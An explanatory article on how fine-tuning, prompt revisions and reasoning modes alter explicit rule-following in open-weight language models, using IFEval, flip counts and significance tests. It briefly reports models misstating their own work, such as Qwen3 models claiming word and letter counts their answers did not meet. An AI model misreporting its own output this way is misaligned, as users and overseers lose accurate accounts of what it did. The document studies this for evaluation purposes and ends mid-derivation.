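# How fine-tuning and prompt revisions change rule-following in open-weight language models

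## What it means for a model to follow explicit rules, and what can change it

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts, determine that distribution. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines a model as open-weight when anyone can freely download its weights. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, also require the tokenizer, a description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to answer requests instead of just continuing a text.

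A constraint is an explicit rule that a response either satisfies or breaks, such as answering in at most 80 words, using no commas, or replying in JSON. Constraint adherence is how often a model's responses satisfy the constraints they were given. Adherence can change after release, because anyone who downloads a model can train it further and can rewrite the standing text that precedes each conversation. Either step may make the model obey some rules more often and others less, even when nobody intended to change how it follows rules. When the cause is optimisation for a score, "reward-driven drift" is a convenient description, though not an established term.

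### The ways to change a model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to reproduce example responses. The developer collects pairs of a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, and adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

so that each token of the example becomes more probable given the tokens before it. The model tends to pick up whatever the examples have in common, including their length, layout and sign-offs. A LoRA adapter (short for low-rank adaptation) makes such training cheaper. The original weights stay fixed and training adjusts only a small set of added ones, so an owner who keeps the two apart can remove the adapter and have the old model back.

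Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Some pipelines first train a reward model to predict which response people would prefer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips that step and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own responses and a program scores them. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name for a method that puts a verification function where the reward model used to be, and applied it both to mathematics and to instructions that code can check. Training then seeks the weights that maximise the expected reward,

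$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,],$$

where $r$ is often just 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. An algorithm such as GRPO, which scores each response relative to others sampled for the same prompt, carries out the optimisation. Notice that a constraint in the prompt has no bearing on $r$ unless someone writes it into the verifier.

The system prompt is text that the operator places before the user's first message, usually to set a role and some standing rules. Changing it requires no training. A model may still receive a system prompt when the operator writes none. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Qwen2.5 models have a default one in their chat templates, the code that formats a conversation for the model.

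### One customer-service model through three changes

Suppose a retailer downloads an instruction-tuned model to answer customers. The system prompt says each reply must be at most 80 words, contain no bullet points, never use the word "guarantee", and end with a fixed line that tells the customer how to reach a person. We'll call this setup version 0 and assume the model mostly follows these four rules.

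The retailer then trains a LoRA adapter on 5,000 good answers by its human staff to produce version 1. The staff wrote in paragraphs, so the ban on bullet points probably becomes easier to follow. But they also wrote 120-word answers and signed them with their own names, and SFT makes the model more likely to do the same. If the training prompts included the 80-word rule, the examples taught the model to disregard it.

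In *SAFE-DRIFT*, Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026) call side effects of this sort off-target drift, and select training examples under an explicit limit on it. The benchmark *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests whether models follow instructions that SFT data rarely contain, such as giving advice with no bullet points, lists or paragraph breaks. On its English questions about unconventional formatting, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct scored 21.7%, and the variant that reasons before it answers scored 57.9%. These scores compare finished models, so they cannot show that SFT caused the failures.

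Next, someone adds "be warm and thorough" to the system prompt, creating version 2. The weights are the same as in version 1, but it is hard to be thorough within an 80-word limit. Dong and colleagues tried several system prompts on a test that counts a case as solved only if the model passes ten variants of the same request. Some personas lowered that score by up to 8.2%. One of them lowered Qwen3-8B's score considerably but barely changed Llama-3.3-70B's. A system prompt that urged the models to follow instructions did not improve the score.

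The retailer then produces version 3 by running RLVR, with a program that awards 1 when the reply states the correct refund and 0 otherwise. A correct 80-word reply with the closing line earns the same reward as a correct 200-word reply without it. If working through the sums at length makes the right figure more likely, training favours longer replies. The model may well keep avoiding "guarantee", because nothing in the reward discourages that. If a customer now complains that the closing line has gone, any of three changes could be the cause.

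### Counting obeyed rules with IFEval

To find out which change did it, the retailer has to count how often the model follows each rule. Most of the evidence relies on IFEval, a benchmark that Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* and built from constraints that a short program can check. It has 541 prompts and 25 constraint types, including word counts, required and forbidden words, all-lowercase text, JSON output and an exact closing phrase. Three of the retailer's four rules have a direct counterpart in IFEval. Zhou and colleagues made the prompts by adding one to three randomly chosen constraints to the end of a basic request, using a language model to discard illogical combinations and rephrase the rest, and then editing the results by hand.

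*M-IFEval* (Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues, 2025), which extends the benchmark to Spanish, French and Japanese, reports that the English original has 305 prompts with one constraint, 179 with two and 57 with three. Of these 834 constraints, 66 ban commas and only ten require the model to choose from fixed options. A model that went from passing all ten to failing all ten would lose about 1.2 points of the share of constraints satisfied. This is one reason a steady total can hide flips (items that pass before a change and fail after it, or the reverse) and gains on some rules that offset losses on others.

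The checks can be scored strictly or loosely. Strict scoring runs the program on the response as written. Loose scoring runs it on eight versions of the response: the original, plus every combination of deleting markdown asterisks, deleting the first line and deleting the last line. The response passes if any version does. This avoids failing a response only because it puts the required closing phrase in bold or opens with "Sure, here it is:". But it also passes some responses that broke the rule, such as a reply that meets the word limit only after its first line is deleted. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the loose score as a supplement to the strict one. If strict accuracy falls after a fine-tune but loose accuracy holds, the model has probably started adding an opening pleasantry or using more bold type.

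Two accuracies follow from the individual checks. Let there be $N$ prompts, let prompt $i$ contain $m_i$ constraints, and let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if the response satisfies the $j$-th of them and 0 if not. Then

$$\text{prompt-level accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{m_i} c_{ij}, \qquad \text{constraint-level accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{m_i} c_{ij}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i}.$$

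Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts for which the model satisfies every constraint. Constraint-level accuracy, which Zhou and colleagues call instruction-level accuracy, is the share of all constraints that the model satisfies. In their strict results, GPT-4 reached 76.9% at the prompt level and 83.6% at the constraint level.

Constraint-level accuracy can be lower than prompt-level accuracy, even though it gives credit for partial success. Suppose a model is tested on two prompts, and it satisfies the only constraint in one and breaks all three constraints in the other. Prompt-level accuracy is 1/2, while constraint-level accuracy is 1/(1+3), or 1/4. If the model instead satisfies two constraints out of three on every prompt, prompt-level accuracy is 0 and constraint-level accuracy is 2/3. The order can reverse because a prompt with three constraints counts three times in constraint-level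 accuracy and once in prompt-level accuracy. Calculating the share of constraints satisfied in each prompt and averaging those shares removes this effect. The resulting figure is never below prompt-level accuracy, because a fully passed prompt adds the same amount to both and a partly passed prompt adds only to the averaged share.

IFEval scores have risen substantially since 2023. Dong and colleagues measured GPT-5 at 95.9%, and among open-weight models Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct at 92.1%, Qwen3-8B at 87.6% and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 73.0%. The strongest models now score too high for the benchmark to show much further improvement, but the scores of the small models that people commonly fine-tune can still rise or fall.

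### Why open weights make a change traceable

Because the retailer has every version's weights on its own disk, it can run versions 1 and 3 on the same prompts. It can also swap parts between versions, for instance by giving version 3 the original system prompt. If the closing line comes back, the prompt edit was at least part of the cause. *InstructReplay* (2026), which studies how to preserve a model's general behaviour while fine-tuning it on new facts, similarly tests every checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) on identical question sets, including the first 120 IFEval prompts in a fixed order. With only 120 prompts, each prompt accounts for about 0.8 percentage points of the score.

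Users of a hosted closed model often cannot do this, a difficulty Michaelov and colleagues call the versioning problem. They cite a test of whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can recognise prime numbers, in which results from the March and June 2023 versions differed by as much as 60%. Both GPT-3.5 versions are no longer available, so nobody can rerun the comparison. Providers do publish dated versions of some models, but Michaelov and colleagues knew of no provider that let users fix the exact version, promised lasting access to it and gave assurances on both points. Most chat products also put a hidden system prompt before the user's text, and that prompt can change without notice.

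The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the permanence of open weights as a risk because the developer cannot recall old copies or make anyone update, whereas the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to all its users at once. That permanence also makes regressions easier to trace, since old copies remain available for comparison.

The service a customer gets from a rented open-weight model depends partly on the company hosting it. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) argue that customers use a particular provider's endpoint at a particular time. They found that hosts of the same nominal model differed in speed, context length and error handling. Li and colleagues work for a company in this market, and they did not measure whether the hosts' answers were equally good, so their data are not direct evidence about rule-following. A host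 may also withdraw a model. Together AI retired its DeepSeek-V3 endpoint during the work on *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of long coding sessions, before a planned re-audit. Because the weights were public, the same checkpoint was available through another service.

Hardware, software versions and quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision) can all alter the output of even a private copy of a model, so the owner has to record them with the weights. The owner also cannot tell from the weights what data the original developer trained on. The retailer can work out which of its own changes made the model break a rule, but it may never learn why version 0 followed that rule.

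### Change between versions and change within a conversation

"Drift" can also mean a change within a single conversation, while the weights and system prompt stay the same. For example, a model may respect a word limit in its first reply and exceed it in its sixth. This differs from a change between versions and can happen without fine-tuning. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, measures it with DriftBench, in which seven models revise research proposals over six turns while the user keeps asking for more novelty or another component. According to one of the two judge models, the share of pressured runs in which a model stretched or broke a rule despite correctly restating the brief's rules when asked ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B, so forgetting does not explain these failures.

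Testing each version's prompts in fresh, single-turn conversations separates the effect of training from the effect of conversation length. If the retailer compared version 0 on opening questions with version 3 on long complaints, it could easily attribute a difference to training when conversation length caused it.

### What automatic checks miss

A program can count the words in a reply but has no simple way to decide whether it is courteous. Zhou and colleagues restricted IFEval to verifiable constraints because it is so unclear what would satisfy a request such as "write with a funny tone". Rules that apply only in certain cases, or to only part of a reply, are also hard for a program to check. "Mention the returns policy only if the customer asks about it" requires a judgement about what the customer asked, and "keep the apology to one sentence" requires finding the apology. Kruthof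 wrote all 234 hard constraints in DriftBench to be checkable from the text of a proposal, but programs could check only 104 of them.

A response can also satisfy explicit rules without being useful. A one-word reply meets a ban on commas and an 80-word limit, whether or not it answers the customer's question. In its evaluation of a family of Arabic-centric open models, *Jais 2* (2026) guards against some of this by giving zero to any response that is incoherent, highly repetitive or in the wrong language, however many explicit constraints it meets.

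The tests themselves can also contain errors. Dong and colleagues found an IFEval prompt that required the "#" character at least four times, although the checker accepted only letters from a to z. Another prompt told the model to repeat a sentence containing commas and also to avoid commas. An item that no response can pass lowers the score but has little effect on a comparison, because it fails both before and after the change. A checker error that depends on style is more harmful. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), which presents a benchmark with up to 20 instructions per prompt, describes an audit against human labels that found a checker mistaking an opening code fence (the line of backticks that begins a code block) for a short title. With that bug, a fine-tune that only taught a model to open with a code fence could have appeared to make it follow the title rule more often.

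## How an unchanged total can hide gains and losses

Suppose the retailer runs version 0 and version 3 on the same 541 IFEval prompts, and their prompt-level accuracies are almost equal. Version 3 may still fail dozens of prompts that version 0 passed, and pass about as many that version 0 failed. To find out, the retailer has to compare the two versions' results prompt by prompt.

### Net change and total flips

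Every prompt falls into one of four groups. Let $a$ be the number that pass both before and after the change, $b$ the number that pass before and fail after (hurt), $c$ the number that fail before and pass after (helped), and $d$ the number that fail both times. With $N = a+b+c+d$ prompts, the old accuracy is $(a+b)/N$ and the new accuracy is $(a+c)/N$. It follows that

$$\text{net change} = \frac{c-b}{N}, \qquad \text{total flips} = \frac{c+b}{N}.$$

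The net change is the number of cases helped minus the number hurt, and the total number of flips is the sum of the two. The net change is small whenever the two counts are close, even if both are large.

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, tested the open-weight model Qwen3-14B on IFEval with its built-in reasoning mode switched off and then on. Reasoning helped 4.8% of prompts and hurt 5.4%, so accuracy fell by about 0.6 points while 10.2% of prompts flipped. Those percentages correspond to the following counts:

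| | Passes with thinking on | Fails with thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Passes with thinking off | 385 | 29 |
| Fails with thinking off | 26 | 101 |

The totals are 414 passes with thinking off and 411 with it on. Based on these totals alone, the number of flips could be anywhere from 3 to 257. The upper limit is 47.5% of the benchmark, with 130 flips from pass to fail and 127 from fail to pass.

The counts also give two ratios that *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) describes in its account of earlier research. Backward trust compatibility is the share of old passes that are still passes, $a/(a+b)$, here 93%. Backward error compatibility is the share of current failures that are not new, $d/(b+d)$, here 78%. So Qwen3-14B passes more than a fifth of the prompts it fails with thinking on when thinking is off. A user who had learned to work around the old failures would not know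 to expect these new ones.

Flips can cancel in two quite different ways. If constraint type $t$ has $n_t$ of the $n$ constraints in the benchmark and its pass rate changes by $\Delta_t$, then constraint-level accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = \sum_t \frac{n_t}{n}\,\Delta_t .$$

A model might start breaking the comma ban on ten prompts and start obeying it on ten others. Then $\Delta_t$ is zero for commas, and the model is no worse at avoiding them than before. If it instead starts breaking the comma ban on ten prompts and starts meeting a word limit on ten, the total is still unchanged, but compliance with the comma ban has fallen by about 15 percentage points (10 of 66 constraints). This second case is called reallocation. Both cases produce twenty flips, so telling them apart requires a breakdown by constraint type.

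### What changes when Qwen3 and Hunyuan models think first

Senthil Kumar compared five Qwen3 models, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four Hunyuan models from Tencent with thinking on and off. The models write a reasoning trace before the final answer when thinking is on and answer directly when it is off. The weights and task prompt stay the same, and only a signal in the chat template differs (for Qwen3, an empty reasoning block makes the model skip the trace). Senthil Kumar removed the traces and ran IFEval's strict checks on the final answers alone. The models used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so randomness should have little effect on the results.

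The experiment switched the model's mode between the two runs without any training. It shows how many flips a nearly steady total can hide, but it doesn't measure how many a fine-tune or a prompt revision would cause.

| Model | Accuracy, thinking off (%) | Accuracy, thinking on (%) | Net change (points) | Helped (%) | Hurt (%) | Flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.48 | 58.96 | −3.52 | 8.3 | 11.8 | 20.1 |
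| Qwen3-4B | 73.01 | 70.61 | −2.40 | 5.5 | 7.9 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.05 | 73.75 | −1.30 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.52 | 75.97 | −0.55 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.16 | 73.94 | −2.22 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 11.5 |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 48.06 | 49.72 | +1.66 | 13.1 | 11.3 | 24.4 |
| Hunyuan-4B | 61.37 | 64.70 | +3.33 | 12.6 | 9.1 | 21.6 |
| Hunyuan-7B | 63.40 | 63.40 | 0.00 | 11.8 | 11.6 | 23.5 |
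| Hunyuan-A13B | 70.98 | 72.46 | +1.48 | 10.4 | 8.5 | 18.9 |

Every Qwen3 model lost accuracy, by 0.55 to 3.52 points, while 10 to 20% of prompts flipped. Three of the Hunyuan models gained accuracy. Hunyuan-7B had the same accuracy in both modes, to two decimal places, even though nearly a quarter of its prompts flipped. (For the Hunyuan models, helped minus hurt differs from the reported net change by one or two prompts. The discrepancy is too small to matter here.)

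Senthil Kumar repeated the Qwen3 comparison with two other random seeds. The net change had the same direction at every model size and varied by at most 0.55 points, or three prompts. The 14B model's entire net change was also three prompts.

#### The Planning and Precision groups

To see which rules the flips affected, Senthil Kumar sorted IFEval's 25 constraint types into three groups by how their pass rates changed when Qwen3 had thinking on. The Precision group contains the nine types with consistently lower pass rates: all capitals, all lowercase, no commas, quotation marks around the whole answer, an exact ending, repeating the prompt, giving two separated responses, adding a postscript, and answering in a given language. The Planning group contains five types that mostly held steady or improved and seemed to require planning across the whole answer: the number of words, the frequency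 of a letter, the number of highlighted sections, the number of placeholders, and a rule that combines a paragraph count with a required first word. The other eleven types, which include JSON format, forbidden words and the number of bullet points, showed no stable direction and form the Neutral group.

Across the five Qwen3 models, thinking raised the pass rate by 5.3 points for Planning constraints and 0.6 points for Neutral constraints, but lowered it by 8.5 points for Precision constraints. Overall, constraint-level accuracy fell by an average of only 1.9 points. If the retailer's model behaved the same way, thinking would help it keep to 80 words but make it more likely to miss the closing line.

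Senthil Kumar defined the groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so those results cannot also confirm them. The average of the types that fell will be negative even if chance caused some of the falls. The names also describe the groups only loosely. Several Neutral types involve counting too, such as the number of sentences, bullet points or uses of a keyword, so knowing that a rule requires counting would not have been enough to predict its group.

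The Hunyuan models are a better test because Senthil Kumar applied the labels to them without changing anything. In all four models, Planning improved by 10.6 to 20.1 points and Precision worsened by 5.3 to 9.6 points. This is the study's best evidence that thinking shifts adherence from some rules to others, particularly since the Hunyuan totals moved in the opposite direction from the Qwen3 totals. Still, both families answered the same 541 prompts, so a few odd prompts could have influenced both results. The Hunyuan figures also average over types, so a type with few constraints counts as much as one with many.

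A group that improves overall can still include losses. In a trace analysis of 773 Planning results from the five Qwen3 models, thinking helped 73 and hurt 39.

#### How much of the loss comes from longer answers

A longer answer has more places for a stray comma or capital letter. Thinking raised the mean length of the final answer at every Qwen3 size, by 11 to 67 words. The median rose only for the 1.7B model, by 16 words, and fell slightly for the others. So a minority of much longer answers accounts for most of the increase in the mean.

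Senthil Kumar then kept only the pairs in which the two answers had similar word counts:

| Pairs kept | Share of pairs (%) | Planning (points) | Precision (points) | Neutral (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | +5.3 | −8.5 | +0.6 |
| Lengths within 30% | 58 | +4.5 | −1.6 | 0.0 |
| Lengths within 20% | 43 | +3.6 | −1.8 | +0.5 |
| Lengths within 10% | 24 | +4.7 | −2.3 | +1.9 |

Matching answers on length shrinks the Precision loss from 8.5 points to about 2 but barely changes the Planning gain. Matching cannot establish that length causes three quarters of the Precision loss, because it discards the pairs in which thinking changed the answer most. Breaking a rule can also change the length. An answer that gives one response where the prompt asked for two will probably be shorter, so matching on length removes some of these failures whatever caused them. Senthil Kumar therefore treats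 the analysis as a robustness check, not as an estimate of what length causes.

#### Whether the traces and internal activations explain the flips

To test whether the model breaks rules because its traces don't address them, Senthil Kumar used a separate model, trained for search, to score how relevant each part of a trace was to the constraint. For Planning constraints, the highest score in the trace was almost uncorrelated with success ($r \approx 0.02$). For Precision constraints, the correlation was slightly negative ($r \approx -0.05$), but a different relevance measure gave a positive one ($r \approx 0.21$), so little can be concluded from that result.

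A model can attend to a rule and still break it. Qwen3-1.7B planned two poems of 150 words each to reach a 300-word minimum and ended its answer by claiming that it contained 300 words, but the answer contained 247. Qwen3-4B had to use the letter "i" fewer than six times. It checked the letter repeatedly in its trace and reported a total of five, but used it 69 times.

Senthil Kumar also tried activation patching, a technique that copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see whether the outcome changes. For a constraint that had flipped, the procedure was as follows:

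1. Run the mode that passed, and store what each layer computed while the model read the prompt.
2. Run the mode that failed, but replace the output of one component in one layer with the stored values.
3. Let the model write a new answer, and check whether it now satisfies the constraint.

Across four Qwen3 sizes from 1.7B to 14B, patches restored on average 32 to 58% of the Precision flips and 14 to 40% of the Planning flips. The gap between the two categories grew from 8 points in the smallest model to about 30 in the largest. At least one patch worked for 52% of the 156 Precision flips and 31% of the 59 Planning flips. These patches can supply only what the model computed while reading the prompt, so the lower Planning rates fit the idea that some Planning gains depend on working through the problem in the trace.

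However, the patches for Planning moved values from thinking on to thinking off, while those for Precision did the reverse, so the two rates describe different kinds of failure. The choice of component to patch made little difference, since attention and the other main component differed by at most 1.2 points within each model and group. Senthil Kumar takes this to mean that the relevant information is spread through the network. But we would also expect this if many of these answers were close calls that almost any disturbance could change back. Patching in values from an unrelated prompt would help distinguish the two explanations.

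#### A different set of rules when a prompt asks for reasoning

*When Thinking Fails*, by Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), examines the same question using chain-of-thought prompting, which tells the model to reason step by step before it answers. Of the 14 models in their IFEval results, 13 satisfied fewer constraints when prompted this way. Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 75.2% to 59.0% on loose scoring. The exception, Mixtral-8x7B, rose from 53.0% to 56.4%.

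Li and colleagues read all 541 IFEval samples by hand to see where reasoning made a difference. As with Qwen3, it often hurt rules about lowercase text, repeating the prompt and ending on an exact phrase. But in their samples, reasoning helped models wrap answers in quotation marks, which thinking consistently hurt in Qwen3. It also led models to exceed word limits, whereas Qwen3 did better on word counts with thinking on. These differences could come from the models, the scoring, or the added prompt text, which a mode switch doesn't involve. Whatever the cause, the Planning and Precision split doesn't hold for reasoning in general, and there is even less reason to expect fine-tuning to help and hurt the same rules.

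If Qwen3-14B always used the better mode for each prompt, it would pass 440 prompts, or 81.3%, well above its accuracy in either mode. Reasoning does help on some prompts, but it is hard to tell in advance which ones. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to decide when a model should reason. With it, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 68.8%, compared with 63.6% without reasoning and 57.7% with reasoning every time. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 69.7% with the classifier, but did better when it never reasoned.

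### Flips in earlier research on model updates

Researchers studied this problem in image classifiers before they studied it in language models. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) call an item that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong a negative flip, and define the negative flip rate as $b/N$ in the notation above. They compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If the differences split evenly, replacing one classifier with the other would introduce errors on 5.2% of the images without any intended change. Replacing AlexNet, an early image classifier, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 still produced a negative flip rate of 3%.

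To compare tasks of different difficulty, Yan and colleagues divide the negative flip rate by the rate expected if the two models' errors were unrelated, which is the old model's accuracy times the new model's error rate. The ratio was about 30% for image classifiers that they simply trained twice. The same calculation for Qwen3-14B gives 29%. The tasks are too different for the match to mean much, but switching on thinking evidently changed where a substantial share of the errors occurred.

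The closest precedent for an owner of open-weight models is *MUSCLE*, in which Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) replaced a base model with its successor and trained a new LoRA adapter for the same task. When they moved from Llama 1 to Llama 2, accuracy on the sentence-completion test HellaSwag barely changed, from 72.74% to 72.91%, but 10.27% of the answers went from right to wrong (negative flips). On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, accuracy went from 74.86% to 74.76%, with 11.59% negative flips. Even on the mathematics test GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 24.45% to 33.09%, 8.49% of the answers went from right to wrong. Both the base model and the adapter changed, so we cannot tell which was responsible.

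Echterhoff and colleagues reduced the damage by training the new adapter to imitate the old model on tokens the adapter would otherwise get wrong. This cut negative flips on HellaSwag by about 40%. It also raised accuracy by 6.6 points, so part of the reduction probably came from the model being better overall. They also point out that counting flips misses changes between two wrong answers. The same can happen with rule-following. If replies to a customer grow from 85 words to 300, they break the 80-word limit both times, so the flip count stays at zero.

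Gains and losses often balance, even though a model that passes three quarters of its items has three times as many passes to lose as failures to correct. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, investigated this in models compressed by quantisation or by removing parts. Across six quantisation schemes and seven tasks, accuracy changed by no more than 2 points, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong.

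Their explanation relies on the margin, the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. Compression adds small errors to the probabilities, and these are more likely to change the answer when the margin is narrow. Wrong answers tend to have narrower margins. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Llama-2-70B had an average margin of 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. After one form of 4-bit compression, 5.0% of its right answers changed and 13.2% of its wrong ones did. The wrong answers changed at a higher rate but were fewer, so the gains among them roughly offset the losses among the right ones.

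Qwen3-14B shows the same pattern. With thinking on, it failed 7% of the prompts it passed without thinking, and passed 20% of those it failed without thinking. That would make sense if many of the failures were near misses, though Senthil Kumar did not measure how close responses came to passing.

Dutta and colleagues also found that flips track the KL divergence, a measure of how far two models' probability distributions differ. On MMLU the rank correlation was 0.981, so an owner might be able to estimate flips from the divergence without scoring any answers. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports that the relation depends on the text used to measure it, so a divergence measured on general text would not convert directly into a number of broken rules.

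Fine-tuned language models are the subject of *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, in which Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) count both kinds of flip across almost 30 combinations of model and training. Their tests are multiple-choice, so some flips are only lucky guesses that later turn out wrong. With $k$ options, average accuracy $\bar a$ before and after training, and random guessing, they estimate the rate of such chance losses as

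$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-\bar a^{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,\bigl(1-\bar a^{\text{post}}\bigr),$$

and subtract it from the observed rate. The first factor estimates how often the old model guessed correctly, and the second is how often the new model is wrong. IFEval has no answer options, so this formula does not carry over. Running the same version twice would give a comparable baseline for any setup that samples its answers.

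Some of what looked like lost knowledge after fine-tuning was a failure to follow the answer format. Harmon and colleagues found that one mathematics model trained with GRPO lost points mainly because it followed the prompt poorly and sometimes produced random multilingual text. Models trained on code reasoning gave a number when the question asked for the letter of an option, or put the answer inside Python code. These observations come from reading individual responses, so they show that the problem occurs but not how common it was.

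### Testing whether the gains and losses balance

If flips occur even between two identically trained models, the retailer needs to know how lopsided they must be before it concludes that a change made the model better or worse. McNemar's test is the standard method for paired pass-or-fail results. Suppose the change has no net effect. Then each flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. With $n = b + c$ flips, the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one is

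$$p = \min\!\left(1,\; 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{n}{k}\, 2^{-n}\right).$$

Prompts that pass both times or fail both times do not enter the formula, because they provide no evidence about direction.

Senthil Kumar did not run such a test on the flips, but the counts are enough to run one. For Qwen3-14B, 26 flips helped and 29 hurt, which gives $p \approx 0.79$, so there is no detectable net change. Even for Qwen3-1.7B, where accuracy fell by 3.5 points, 45 flips helped and 64 hurt, which gives $p \approx 0.08$ and misses the usual threshold of 0.05. None of the five Qwen3 models reaches that threshold alone. The drop in accuracy across all five is more suggestive, though the models belong to one family and answered the same prompts.

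Comparing the versions prompt by prompt makes the test much more sensitive than treating the two accuracies as separate samples. For Qwen3-14B, the standard error of the net change is about 1.4 points with pairing and 2.6 without. Even with pairing, IFEval is too small to detect modest changes. With 55 flips, $p$ falls below 0.05 only if the split is 19 to 36 or more uneven, a net change of about 3 points or more.

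A high $p$-value means only that gains and losses are roughly balanced. The versions can still behave differently. If 200 items improved and 200 got worse, $p$ would be 1. The test also assumes that each item flips independently of the others, but constraints in the same prompt share a single response, so one bad answer can break three rules at once. A test of all 834 constraints together should therefore resample whole prompts.

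### What a breakdown by rule type can establish

To look for reallocation, the retailer could make a table of flips for each of IFEval's 25 constraint types and run McNemar's test on every row. Suppose that for one type the change helped 1 constraint and hurt 10. Then

$$p = 2 \times \frac{1 + 11}{2^{11}} \approx 0.012,$$

which looks convincing. But the retailer has run 25 tests. If each had a 5% chance of a false alarm and they were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 72%. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives $0.05/25 = 0.002$. The result of 1 against 10 fails that threshold.

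For a type to pass, the flips have to be very one-sided:

| Flips in the less common direction | Flips needed in the other direction | $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.0020 |
| 1 | 13 | 0.0018 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.0013 |

Detecting a change takes at least 10 flips, all in the same direction. This is hard to meet on IFEval, which has about 33 constraints per type on average. If fine-tuning broke a rule in one case out of five and never improved it, a type of average size would produce about seven flips, and the change would usually go undetected. Ten losses would be enough for the comma ban, but the fixed-options rule has only ten constraints, so all of them would have to flip.

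Holm's method is a little less strict. It compares the smallest $p$-value with $0.05/25$, the next smallest with $0.05/24$, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. This helps when several types have clearly changed, but the smallest $p$-value still has to meet the threshold of 0.002.

Testing fewer rules helps more. If the retailer decided beforehand to test only the four rules in its system prompt, its threshold would be 0.0125, and the same result of 1 against 10 would just pass. The retailer must choose the rules before it sees the results, because testing only the four types that appear to have changed would bring back the problem the correction is meant to solve. The same applies to the Planning and Precision groups, which someone could now specify in advance for a new model.

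So a table by type from a single IFEval run can show a large change in a common rule and suggest which other rules need more test prompts. The same is true of breakdowns by type after LoRA training, where the counts are just as small. A row without losses doesn't show that a rule is safe. If a model passes all ten constraints of a type both before and after a change, the true rate of new failures could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If it passes all 66 comma constraints both times, that limit falls to about 4%.

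## When the reward ignores the rule

The retailer's refund reward does not measure compliance with any of the four rules in the system prompt, but training on it can still change how often the model follows them. The direction and size of the change depend on how the model's correct replies differ from its wrong ones.

### How a reward changes behaviour it doesn't score

Many reinforcement learning set-ups include a KL penalty, a term that discourages the model from moving far from its starting version. Let $p_0(y \mid x)$ be the starting model's probability of giving response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $r(x,y)$ be the reward. For each prompt, training then seeks the distribution $p$ that maximises

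$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y \mid x)} .$$

A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to where it started. To find the best $p$, define

$$p_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{p_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Solving this for $r$ and substituting the result into $J$ gives

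$$J(p) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_\beta).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $p$. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so $p_\beta$ is the optimum. This policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Now let $a(y)$ be 1 if a response follows some rule and 0 if it doesn't. Write $\lambda = 1/\beta$, and let $A(\lambda)$ be the probability that the optimal policy follows the rule. Differentiating with respect to $\lambda$ gives

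$$\frac{dA}{d\lambda} = \mathbb{E}[ra] - \mathbb{E}[r]\,\mathbb{E}[a] = \mathrm{Cov}(r,a).$$

As the penalty weakens, adherence changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the reward and the rule. If the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, and $q$ is the probability of a correct response, then

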